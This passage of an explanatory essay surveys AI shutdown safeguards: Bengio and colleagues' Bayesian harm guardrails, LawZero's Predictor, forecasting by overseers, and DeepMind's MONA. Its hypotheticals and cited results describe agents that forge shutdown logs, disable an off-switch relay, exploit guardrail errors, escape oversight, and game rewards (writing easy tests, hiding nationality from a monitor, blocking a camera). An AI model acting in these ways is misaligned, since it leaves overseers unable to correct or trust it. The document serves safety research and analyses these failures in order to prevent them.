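The same kind of tie appears when an agent can alter the records from which the estimator learns. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which H means that harm has occurred with one in which H means that the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the data cannot favor the real-harm theory, and the ratio of the two posteriors stays equal to the ratio of the priors.

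If the records become false, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose the server agent ignores a stop order and writes "halted" in the log. Under the real-harm theory, the log is accurate and that entry has a probability of, say, 0.02. Under the recorded-harm theory, the probability is 0.98. Each forged entry then multiplies the odds against the real-harm theory by 49. If the two theories start out equally probable, two forged entries reduce the real-harm theory's posterior to about 0.0004. With an α of 0.001, it drops off the shortlist, leaving the guardrail with no theory under which forging the log hides harm.

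The guardrail can still prevent the first forgery. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to be on the shortlist while the records are accurate. If the real-harm theory counts tampering itself as harm, its prediction is enough for the guardrail to block the first attempt and each later one. The guardrail must block every attempt, because the guarantee ends with the first false record. Someone must also put a theory of real harm on the list, which may require a way to elicit latent knowledge.

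### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, or arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and every pull adds some random noise. The agent can see each arm's features but has to infer the hidden list from its rewards. It starts with 1,024 theories, one for each possible list, and gives them all the same prior.

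If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases in which the user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

An episode lasts up to 25 steps, and it also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several thresholds for the probability of an explosion:

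- **Cheating:** it knows the true theory and uses the true risk.
- **Average:** it weights each theory's prediction by its posterior.
- **Largest product:** it follows Proposition 3.3, although the data aren't independent and some theories are indistinguishable.
- **Shortlist:** it follows Proposition 4.5, with various values of α.

The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths with a low threshold but many with a threshold of 0.1, even though it used the exact risks. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk of death at each of 25 steps has about a 93 percent chance of dying in the episode. The threshold for a single action must therefore be far lower than the risk people would accept for the whole deployment.

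With the averaging guardrail, the agent also had no deaths at low thresholds and many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail. The shortlist's results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions, so the agent earned more but died often, and at a threshold of 0.1 the early deaths began to reduce its earnings. An α close to 0 led the guardrail to reject almost everything, which left few deaths and little reward. For values in between, the shortlist performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The largest-product rule was about as cautious as a shortlist with a low α.

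The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rules balance safety and reward better than a plain average. Their advantage is a guarantee, but each theory in this setting has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90 percent guarantee needs an α below about 0.0001. At values that low, the agent does almost nothing.

A separate test measured how often the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the proposition guarantees. But among actions with a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, for which an overestimate matters less. Anyone who tests an estimator of shutdown influence should therefore report its results on harmful updates separately.

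### The price of caution

Suppose the estimator is calibrated and the server agent proposes 1,000 updates that all look like the one in the three-theory example. A guardrail that averages allows all 1,000, and about 20 of them destroy the relay. A shortlist with an α of 0.01 blocks all 1,000, including about 980 that would have done little or no damage.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the research programme behind LawZero's Predictor, favours the average. It argues that if two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the estimator should give the overall probability of harm rather than rely on one explanation. This is sound if the posterior is trustworthy. With a calibrated average and a threshold of 0.05, no more than about 5 percent of approved actions should cause harm over the long run. The shortlist depends much less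 on the prior, since its bound holds as long as the true theory's prior is not too small. The shortlist is the better choice if a single failure is unacceptable, as it may be when the failure removes the off switch.

Realistic lists of theories require a much smaller α. Bengio suggests a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down. A theory of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, would then have a prior of around 10^−301, and α would have to be smaller still. Even so, data can remove a false theory from the shortlist. If a false theory starts with the same prior as the true one and gives each observation half the probability that the true theory does, a little over 1,000 observations are enough to remove it.

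Data cannot rule out alarming theories that fit everything observed so far. For example, a thousand harmless updates are consistent with the theory that the relay will stop working at update 1,001. If the relay still works after that update, the theory is refuted, but a similar theory about update 1,002 takes its place. Such theories can make the guardrail too cautious. Bengio and colleagues list this as their first open problem and suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

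They take that idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable theories. The agent hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. With suitable theories and enough pessimism, it is also very unlikely to cause any unprecedented event in a chosen class, and its designers don't have to specify the event in advance.

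The shortlist comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The paper's agent imitates a human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory on the shortlist gives to the human taking it, and asks the human the rest of the time. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true theory's prior. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million theories and an α of 10^−14, the agent asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or 1.5 percent of the time, and no clients left in 20 runs. Extreme caution was practical there because the human kept supplying data that distinguished the theories. The exploding bandit has no human to ask, and the episode ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

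*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a simpler method. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it also considers a very large loss possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Whenever its expected value falls below a set level, it hands control to a mentor, who only has to know a safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to perform as well as its best mentor while calling on mentors less and less often. They also prove that it never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so.

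For the server agent, the mentor could be an engineer who installs any update the guardrail blocks. The agent would then be about as safe as the engineer, who might also overwrite the relay.

### If the true theory is missing

None of these results hold if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and an estimator that considers only two theories, both false. If the two theories put the chance of heads at 60 percent and 40 percent, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 percent theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 400 tosses, 20 more heads than tails is not unusual, yet it gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1. Over time, the estimator keeps switching between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

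If the data are independent, all the posterior probability eventually goes to the theories closest to the truth, where closeness is measured by how well a theory predicts the data. A theory that predicts ordinary server logs very well can therefore still be wrong about the relay.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum essay about the paper, argues that this requirement makes the guarantee circular. To know that the list contains the true theory, someone would have to check that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the check the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The essay also says the bound guarantees nothing if the requirement fails.

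The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the shortlist, but a guardrail can work without it if some theory on the shortlist predicts at least as much risk as there really is. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes this point about control systems, which stay safe under a wrong set of models if the set is pessimistic enough about safety. For shutdown, the estimator could include a crude theory that any update touching the relay's folder destroys the relay. This theory would get many details wrong but still protect the relay from those updates. It wouldn't help against an update that reaches the relay by a route nobody has thought of.

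Bengio makes the same distinction between errors in his essay. A false theory that the estimator treats as plausible only makes it too cautious, while a plausible theory that it omits can make it confidently wrong about harm. He hopes to include every theory in the human literature, so that the estimator would miss only what people have also missed. In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues likewise state their guarantee relative to the posterior and leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

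### From the theorem to a working guardrail

The propositions assume exact posteriors. An estimator can compute these for 1,024 theories but not for every program that might describe a company's servers, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate them. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio sees it as an advantage that the approximation can improve with more computing power, even without new data. More computing power would then make the guardrail safer, whereas in most accounts of AI risk it increases the danger.

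Before each action, the guardrail also has to find the theory on the shortlist that gives the highest risk. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. If the search is incomplete, any error makes the action look safer, because the highest risk found can't exceed the highest risk on the full list. If the search overlooks the overwrite theory in the three-theory example, the estimate drops from 0.98 to 0.05. The neural network can also miss theories, and Bengio explains in his essay that sampling from the network doesn't reveal them because it almost never generates them. He proposes a second, more exploratory generator to look for them.

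A complete theory of the world would be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the ones people use to think through what could go wrong before a risky decision. Such bounds might also remove the need for one theory that gets everything right. A partial explanation for the server agent might cover only the update, the files it writes and the relay.

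Defining harm is another difficulty, because people would describe it in ordinary language, while the guardrail needs an event to which it can assign a probability. Bengio and colleagues suggest learning a range of formal interpretations of a description. Under one reading of "the agent has shut down", for example, a copy on another server might not count as the agent. A cautious guardrail would then have to satisfy every plausible reading.

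The last problem on their list is error in the learned estimator. An exact bound would hold for every action, so an agent couldn't defeat it by searching through proposals. But a neural network will underestimate the risk of some actions. An agent rewarded for approved updates has a reason to find those actions, and finding them is easier if the agent has more information than the estimator. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit such loopholes, but leave the question open.

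## Can the estimating model itself be trusted?

An outside estimator helps only if it has no aims of its own. If the estimator that guards the server agent preferred the agent to keep running, it could report a 1 percent risk for an update that it predicted would destroy the relay, and the guardrail would approve the update. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio said that companies now have to choose between a small monitor, which may miss what a more capable agent is doing, and a full-sized language model, which has been through the same kind of training as the agent, so nobody can be sure that it is honest. The interviewer's example was Anthropic, which appeared to be using its Mythos model to monitor itself.

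LawZero's Predictor is meant to estimate probabilities without having aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* as a model that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. The paper attributes unwanted aims in current models to imitating what people write and to training that rewards outputs for their effects, such as pleasing a user. LawZero would remove the first source by changing the data and the second by changing the training.

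### Separating claims from facts

People write to persuade, to reassure and to protect themselves, and a model trained to continue their text learns those habits too. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert all training data into two kinds of record. A factual record would hold a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Everything else would be recorded as a communication act, which includes who said something, where and when, without treating it as true. For example, "The Earth is flat" would be recorded only as a statement that a certain group published.

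The Predictor must also estimate the probability that each such claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why someone made it. Suppose the server agent writes "relay tested, works" in its log, and the relay had a 0.90 probability of working before anyone read the entry. An agent with a working relay always writes this, and one with a broken relay writes it 80 percent of the time, because its developers reward clean logs. The entry then raises the probability only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80), or about 0.92, whereas a model that treated the log as fact would put it at 1.

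Overseers can then ask whether the relay works, rather than what someone would say about it, although the Predictor may still encode information that it can't express in words. The method also depends on sorting the records correctly. If the sorting program files a forged log entry as a direct measurement, the Predictor will treat the entry as true. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the sorting but don't supply an algorithm.

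### Training that ignores consequences

Training minimises the loss, which measures how far the Predictor's probabilities are from the Bayesian posterior and is zero only when they match. An answer that matches the posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor, but it doesn't depend on what the listener will do with it.

Rewarding accurate forecasts would be dangerous. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier proposals for AI oracles, systems that only answer questions, had this flaw because researchers assumed the systems had to be rewarded for good predictions. An oracle trained that way might lie to get more computing power, or try to make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

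Under LawZero's alternative, consequence-invariant training, the loss, the updates to the model and the choice of which version to keep may depend only on a fixed set of past data, not on the real or expected effects of releasing a prediction. Suppose LawZero trained ten Predictors, let each one guard a server for a month and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often. This would break the rule, because a Predictor could do well by making forecasts that alarmed the overseers into stopping the agents it had predicted they would stop. LawZero could still add that month's events to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

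The Predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, since they are part of the world it models, but training never rewards it for causing those effects.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling future events, without changing the past or any prior probabilities, makes no difference to how training updates the model. An example of such a relabelling is swapping heads and tails in tomorrow's coin tosses.

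In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and whatever probability the Predictor announces for a step to the right becomes the true probability. A Predictor could therefore steer the number to +10 by favouring "right" whenever the number was lower and "left" whenever it was higher. But left and right are mirror images here. A consequence-invariant Predictor that gives "right" a probability of 0.7 at +5 must give it 0.3 at −5, so it can't steer the number towards +10 from both places.

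Bengio and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this protection. A Predictor that always steers the number to zero passes, because zero is its own mirror image. Shutdown is also less symmetrical than a coin toss, because "the agent stops tonight" and "the agent keeps running" are rarely equally probable. Nobody can simply swap them, so any protection has to come from subtler symmetries. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how much protection those give, and they say the formal property is hard to test from a model's behaviour.

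### The guardrail rule

Even a Predictor without aims can give a harmful answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but it estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the surrounding software returns no prediction.

The software compares the probability of a harm event H if it releases the answer with the probability if it abstains. It measures both in log-odds, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

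logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(abstain)) ≥ α.

The designers choose the threshold α. With an α of 0.1, the software releases an answer only if that answer raises the odds of harm by less than about 10.5 percent.

To check the server agent, a guardrail could replace the answer with the proposed action, and abstaining with the default action. Let H be the event that the overseers send a stop order tonight and the agent keeps running. The table compares three updates that each raise the risk by about one percentage point:

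| Situation | Risk under the default | Risk with the update | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is certain and the relay is reliable | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| The order is certain and the relay often fails | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| The order has a 1 percent chance and the update destroys the relay | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 3.92 |

A limit on the plain difference does not distinguish between the three updates. In log-odds, the first rise is about ten times as large as the second. The third update passes a limit on plain differences, but it multiplies the odds of harm by about 50, so any reasonable α blocks it.

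This advantage depends on the minimum probability used in the calculation. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues first raise very low probabilities to a small minimum and lower very high ones to a matching maximum. The minimum has to be well below the probability that a stop order is sent and fails. If it were 0.01, both risks in the third row would count as 0.01 and the rise would disappear.

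A limit on log-odds also allows larger increases when the risk is already high. With an α of 0.1, an action can raise a risk of 0.02 to about 0.022, but a risk of 0.50 to about 0.525. The guardrail would therefore allow more damage to a relay that already failed half the time than to a reliable one.

The rule assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. This may not be true of actions, as the expiring relay certificate showed. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a conservative default action.

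### From one output to a whole deployment

The threshold α applies to a single output. A second limit, A_safe, caps the total rise in the log-odds of H over the whole deployment, compared with a system that always abstains.

A hundred outputs that each raise the log-odds by 0.04 would all pass a per-output limit, α, of 0.05. If the rises add up, they total 4, which takes a risk of 0.02 to about 0.53. To keep the total for 1,000 outputs within an A_safe of 0.5, the designers would need an α of 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues leave how the rises combine in practice to be established for each deployment. They also have to assume that the exact posterior would stay within A_safe behind the same guardrail, since the limit on single outputs doesn't ensure this.

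### The chance of a dangerous Predictor

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that underestimates harm passes its own check. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, according to the posterior, deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. Training involves chance, because it starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. Theorem 5.26 limits the probability that it produces a dangerous Predictor:

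P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The two factors refer to loss bands, which are groups of Predictors with about the same loss:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

If, in every band, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million at every step of training. With unlimited computing power, training would reach the posterior anyway, so the theorem matters for the imperfect Predictors that training produces before then.

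The theorem follows from simple algebra once we assume its main requirement, a limit C_bad. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the overall probability is also at most C_bad × R_shell. It is harder to show that this product is small. If C_bad were as large as 1/R_shell, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway. In practice, nobody can compute either factor directly.

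The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio's (2025) talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) compares this to winning at Go by chance. If 1 move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. The 2026 paper gives the example of a chatbot that harms 100 users. For this to happen, the Predictor must wrongly approve 100 messages to each user. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

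C_bad should be small, they argue, because no training signal indicates which Predictors would cause harm. Training could still favour dangerous ones if something it does respond to, such as the gradients, happened to correlate with danger. Researchers could check for this by comparing Predictors with equal losses, and could also search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

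The first of two reasons for doubt concerns the random starting point. Bengio asked in the interview what evil could come from a randomly initialised network, and answered, "Not much, right?" But R_shell covers every band, including those in which the Predictors are nearly as accurate as the posterior. A random network almost never lands in such a band, and one that did would be highly capable. In the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter making a different point doubted that anyone would think it safer to draw random weights until the loss happened to be low, which is what R_shell describes for the most accurate bands.

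The second doubt is specific to shutdown. One of the paper's harm events is "escape from human oversight", in which the system reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for example by copying its weights to an outside server or persuading operators to disable monitoring. Bengio and colleagues expect this to require many coordinated underestimates of harm, which is plausible for a long campaign of persuasion. But the server agent needs only one approved update to destroy the relay, and if the evidence about that update is mixed, a modest underestimate may be enough. If 1 percent of the Predictors in some band make that error, R_shell is at least 0.01, and a C_bad of 100 makes the bound useless. The argument for a small R_shell covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it may not cover the most direct way to break an off switch.

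### Predictions that change what they predict

An estimate about shutdown can affect the shutdown, because the overseers read it. Suppose they ask the estimating model how likely they are to stop the server agent tonight. They relax and stop the agent with probability 0.10 if the forecast is below 0.5, but become nervous and stop it with probability 0.90 if the forecast is 0.5 or higher. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90 would both be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to release one over the other, and the choice largely determines whether the agent keeps running.

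Bengio and colleagues treat the release of a forecast as an intervention. For each value q, the Predictor estimates how likely the event would be if the system released q. A forecast is consistent if

q = Q(event | do(release q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. If several values are consistent, separate software chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. One such rule picks the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, suggest a rule that ignores consequences and picks the forecast that commits least about the future. That rule wouldn't help here, since 0.10 and 0.90 are equally far from 0.5. Whoever writes the rule also gains some influence over the shutdown, though at least others can see it.

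Sometimes no forecast remains accurate once the overseers see it. Suppose a low forecast makes them suspicious, so they stop the agent with probability 0.90, while a high one convinces them that someone else is dealing with the problem, so they stop it with probability 0.10. The software's best option is to release a forecast of 0.5, which will still be off by 0.4.

The method needs accurate answers about forecasts that the system never releases. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and adding the results to the training data.

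### What the guarantee leaves out

Unlike the 2025 bound, which applies to the true risk, this guarantee is relative to the posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards missing from the data. If no record mentions the clean-up script that deletes the relay's settings, even a perfect Predictor may approve the update that triggers the script. The paper on the Predictor also leaves out unintended errors caused by too little data or computing power, even though an agent that knows more than the Predictor could exploit them.

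Other exclusions are deliberate misuse, tampered training data, groups of interacting Predictors, and queries designed to mislead the Predictor. LawZero expects the Predictor to resist misleading queries somewhat, because it would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as words that somebody wrote. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial contest is "hopeless" for the guardrail. An agent that trains separately and learns from the guardrail's refusals may find proposals that the guardrail misjudges.

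His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together in one network, and to keep the agent from optimising where the guardrail is uncertain. This would give up some of the independence that makes an outside estimator attractive. It also wouldn't help with an agent from another company.

The mathematical guarantee requires LawZero to train the Predictor from scratch. Bengio said fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantee, though it might still make the model more honest. LawZero plans to test the method by fine-tuning existing models and by training small ones, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Lu and Bengio would add partly independent controls to the Predictor's assessments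 so that safety doesn't depend on one model.

### Could hidden aims arise anyway?

A critic in the forum discussion argued that a system trained to predict agents over long periods will learn how agents get what they want, and that it might then apply this knowledge to itself and become deceptive by modeling deceptive agents. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that training on human text brings back a model that can play a malicious character.

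Bengio and colleagues agree that the Predictor must model deceivers but deny that it must become one. When it trains on a threatening message, it learns that somebody wrote the message, not that it should write such messages itself. Giving a worse estimate now to serve a later goal would raise its loss, and training would offer no reward to offset the increase. If the data pointed to a hidden malicious agent, an honest Predictor would report a higher risk and the guardrail would block more. The remaining danger is a Predictor with an aim that reduces its accuracy very little. The paper's only answer is its argument that such Predictors are rare.

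Another participant in the discussion placed training methods on a spectrum. At one end is a system that takes many actions a second for years and is rewarded based on a company's share price. A capable system trained that way would almost certainly be a powerful agent. At the other end, training scores each output directly and ignores its effects. An agent could still arise there by accident, but this participant thought it much less likely. The critic agreed that there is a spectrum and that LawZero's methods move away from agency, but expected the safeguards to fail at superhuman ability.

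A third participant pointed out that agency is useful, so a system trained without it might need more computing power to reach the same ability. The extra training could bring some agency back, and it may take experiments to find out which effect is larger. This concern matters less for a guardrail than for a general-purpose system, since Bengio expects a model that specialises in predicting harm to need less computing power.

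### Do predictions become agentic when people act on them?

The critic also thought LawZero draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone plays the moves it rates highest. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the hypothetical example of asking the system how to cure cancer and receiving a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it.

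A reply in the discussion distinguished agents from honest oracles by how they select their outputs. An agent chooses outputs for their results, so its answers depend on how people plan to respond, while an honest oracle gives its best estimate of the truth regardless. Overseers could use this difference to test an estimator. Suppose it estimates an update's influence at 0.07, and the guardrail's threshold is 0.05. If the overseers tell it that the threshold is now 0.08, or 0.06, the estimate should stay at 0.07. An estimator that chose its outputs to get the update installed would have a reason to report a number just below whichever threshold applied, although a capable one might recognise the test.

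The critic's side replied that people may act directly on an oracle's answers, for example by asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it. Bengio agrees that a Predictor can become an agent if someone repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal. LawZero intends to build such an agent and have the guardrail check each action.

The objection is weaker against an estimator that returns one probability for an update that another system proposed, because the estimator can't write the update or suggest a different one. A biased estimator could still steer the server agent by affecting which updates get through, but it would need many proposals to steer the agent far.

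*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also objects that a system that never acts may be unable to choose between causal models that fit the same observations. One commenter replied that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. Bengio answers in the interview that the Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. For the server agent, those records would include every update engineers have installed, though a new update may resemble none of them.

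## Can the overseers forecast the influence themselves?

The overseers could also act as the estimator, so that nobody has to trust the aims of another model. For each update the server agent proposes, they would forecast the answers to two questions:

- **Decision:** if the agent develops a fault that calls for a shutdown, will we still send the stop order?
- **Mechanism:** if we send the order, will it still work?

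The decision question is whether the overseers will stay vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of shutdown after a serious fault.

Suppose the agent proposes to replace its raw error log with a weekly summary. With the raw log, the overseers would send the shutdown order after a serious fault with probability 0.90, and the order would work with probability 0.98. With the summary, these probabilities fall to 0.60 and 0.97. The probability of shutdown drops from 0.882 to 0.582, an influence of −0.30. The slightly less reliable relay accounts for less than 0.01 of this drop, and the rest comes from the overseers being less likely to send the order.

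### What overseers know about themselves

Overseers know things about their own decisions that an outside model can't easily learn, such as how many corrupted files they would tolerate, who answers the phone at 3 a.m., and whether the finance department would fight a shutdown at the end of the month. They know much less about the mechanism. Few would think of the clean-up script that deletes the relay's settings, for example. So it makes sense to leave the mechanism to engineers, a verifier or a Bayesian guardrail, and to ask the overseers only about their decision.

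Overseers can also make their decisions easier to forecast by fixing them in advance. Suppose they adopt a written rule to send the shutdown order whenever the agent corrupts more than ten files. An update can then change their decision only by changing the rule, their willingness to follow it, or the count of corrupted files. But the rule fails if the count comes from the agent's summary. Nobody can list every fault that would justify a shutdown, either.

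### Why people miss their own persuasion

Suppose the overseers all decide that the weekly summary wouldn't make them overlook a serious fault, so they forecast a probability of 0.90 with or without it. Their estimate of the influence is then only −0.009, which is within the threshold of 0.05, so the update passes. Six months later, they have read 25 reassuring summaries, which may all have been accurate when the agent wrote them. When a customer complains about a damaged file, the overseers assume that the customer made a mistake, and the agent keeps running.

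The overseers got the forecast wrong because they imagined viewing the future fault with the same suspicion they felt on the day of the proposal. To get it right, they would have had to predict that evidence they then considered weak would later satisfy them. People have good reason not to expect this of honest evidence, because someone who expects to find an argument convincing tomorrow should already find it partly convincing today. But this reasoning doesn't apply when the agent misleads the overseers or they stop paying attention, which is when the forecast is most needed.

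Overseers may do better if they forecast how other people would react, or run an experiment. They could stage the same serious fault for 40 operators, showing half of them the raw log and half the summary. If 18 of the 20 who see the log send the order but only 12 of the 20 who see the summary do, the summary probably makes operators less likely to send it. They would need nearly 700 operators in each group to have a good chance of detecting a smaller drop in the share who send the order, from 0.90 to 0.85.

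### Nobody can check the forecast for a blocked update

Suppose the agent proposes 100 updates, and the overseers forecast the chance that each one will disable the relay. They approve the 80 that look safe and block the other 20:

| | Updates | Forecast for each | Failures expected | Failures seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Blocked | 20 | 0.30 | 6 | Unknown |

The forecasts for the approved updates look accurate, but the record would be the same whether six of the blocked updates were dangerous or none were. Overseers who block everything unfamiliar may therefore never see evidence that they are too cautious.

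Overseers learn little even from an approved update unless someone tests its effects. A broken relay can go unnoticed until they send an order, so they would need to send a test order after each update. They would also need to stage a serious fault to learn whether they would still notice one.

The same problem arises in decision markets, where experts predict the result of each option and a decision maker then chooses one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses.

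If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn money for correcting the solar forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that a predictor can influence which action people take by misreporting what some of the actions would lead to. An overseer who wants a good record could similarly call every doubtful update dangerous, because the guardrail would then block the update and nobody could check the forecast.

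Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward accuracy about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the overseers approve 5 percent of the dangerous-looking updates at random, each forecast they test this way counts 20 times as much. On average, forecasters then face the same incentives as if the overseers tried every update.

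Random approval also helps separate causes from correlations. The blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* considers bets on Tesla's share price that count only if the company fires Elon Musk. Such bets don't show what firing him would do, since the company might fire him only after other bad news. Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets, notes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that forecasts conditional on a random decision avoid this problem. Overseers who approve risky updates only in quiet weeks would have the same problem, since the relay might survive those updates because the weeks were quiet.

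Random approval is very risky when the updates could disable an off switch. At a rate of 5 percent, about one of the 20 blocked updates would go ahead. The overseers would need about 20 such trials, or 2,000 proposals, to tell whether blocked updates disable the relay 30 percent of the time or only 5 percent. If the forecast of 30 percent is right, about six of those trials would disable the relay. A lower rate of random approval would spread the failures over a longer period, but the overseers would still need about 20 trials. They could reduce the danger by running the trials only while a second, independent off switch is in place.

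*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests a less demanding remedy, scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for the real result. Engineers could install all 100 updates on a copy of the server and score the overseers on whether the copied relay survives. The overseers could then block every dangerous-looking update on the real server. This method works only to the extent that what happens on the copy predicts what would happen on the real server.

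*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a compromise that needs no random choices. It rewards the forecaster mainly for how well the chosen action turns out, and slightly for forecasting that result accurately. If the options differ enough in value, the forecaster does best by steering the decision maker to the best one and forecasting its result honestly. The overseers would get accurate forecasts for the updates they approve, but the forecaster would still have no reason to be accurate about the ones they block.

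### Training an agent on foresight

The closest tested design uses overseers' foresight to train the agent rather than to check its actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses multi-step plans that earn a high reward but that the designers would reject if they understood them. For example, the server agent might stop logging failed backups tonight so that nobody notices a careless update tomorrow.

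Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it values an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, values it by

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent therefore gains nothing from tomorrow's careless update when it decides whether to stop the logging tonight. It would stop the logging only if that earned enough immediate reward or approval.

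Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Tests and code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on a better set of tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.
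- **Loan applications.** The same model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It called a Welsh applicant's debt burden "very low" but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had little money to spare. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decision.
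- **A blocked camera.** An agent on a small grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one, as intended.

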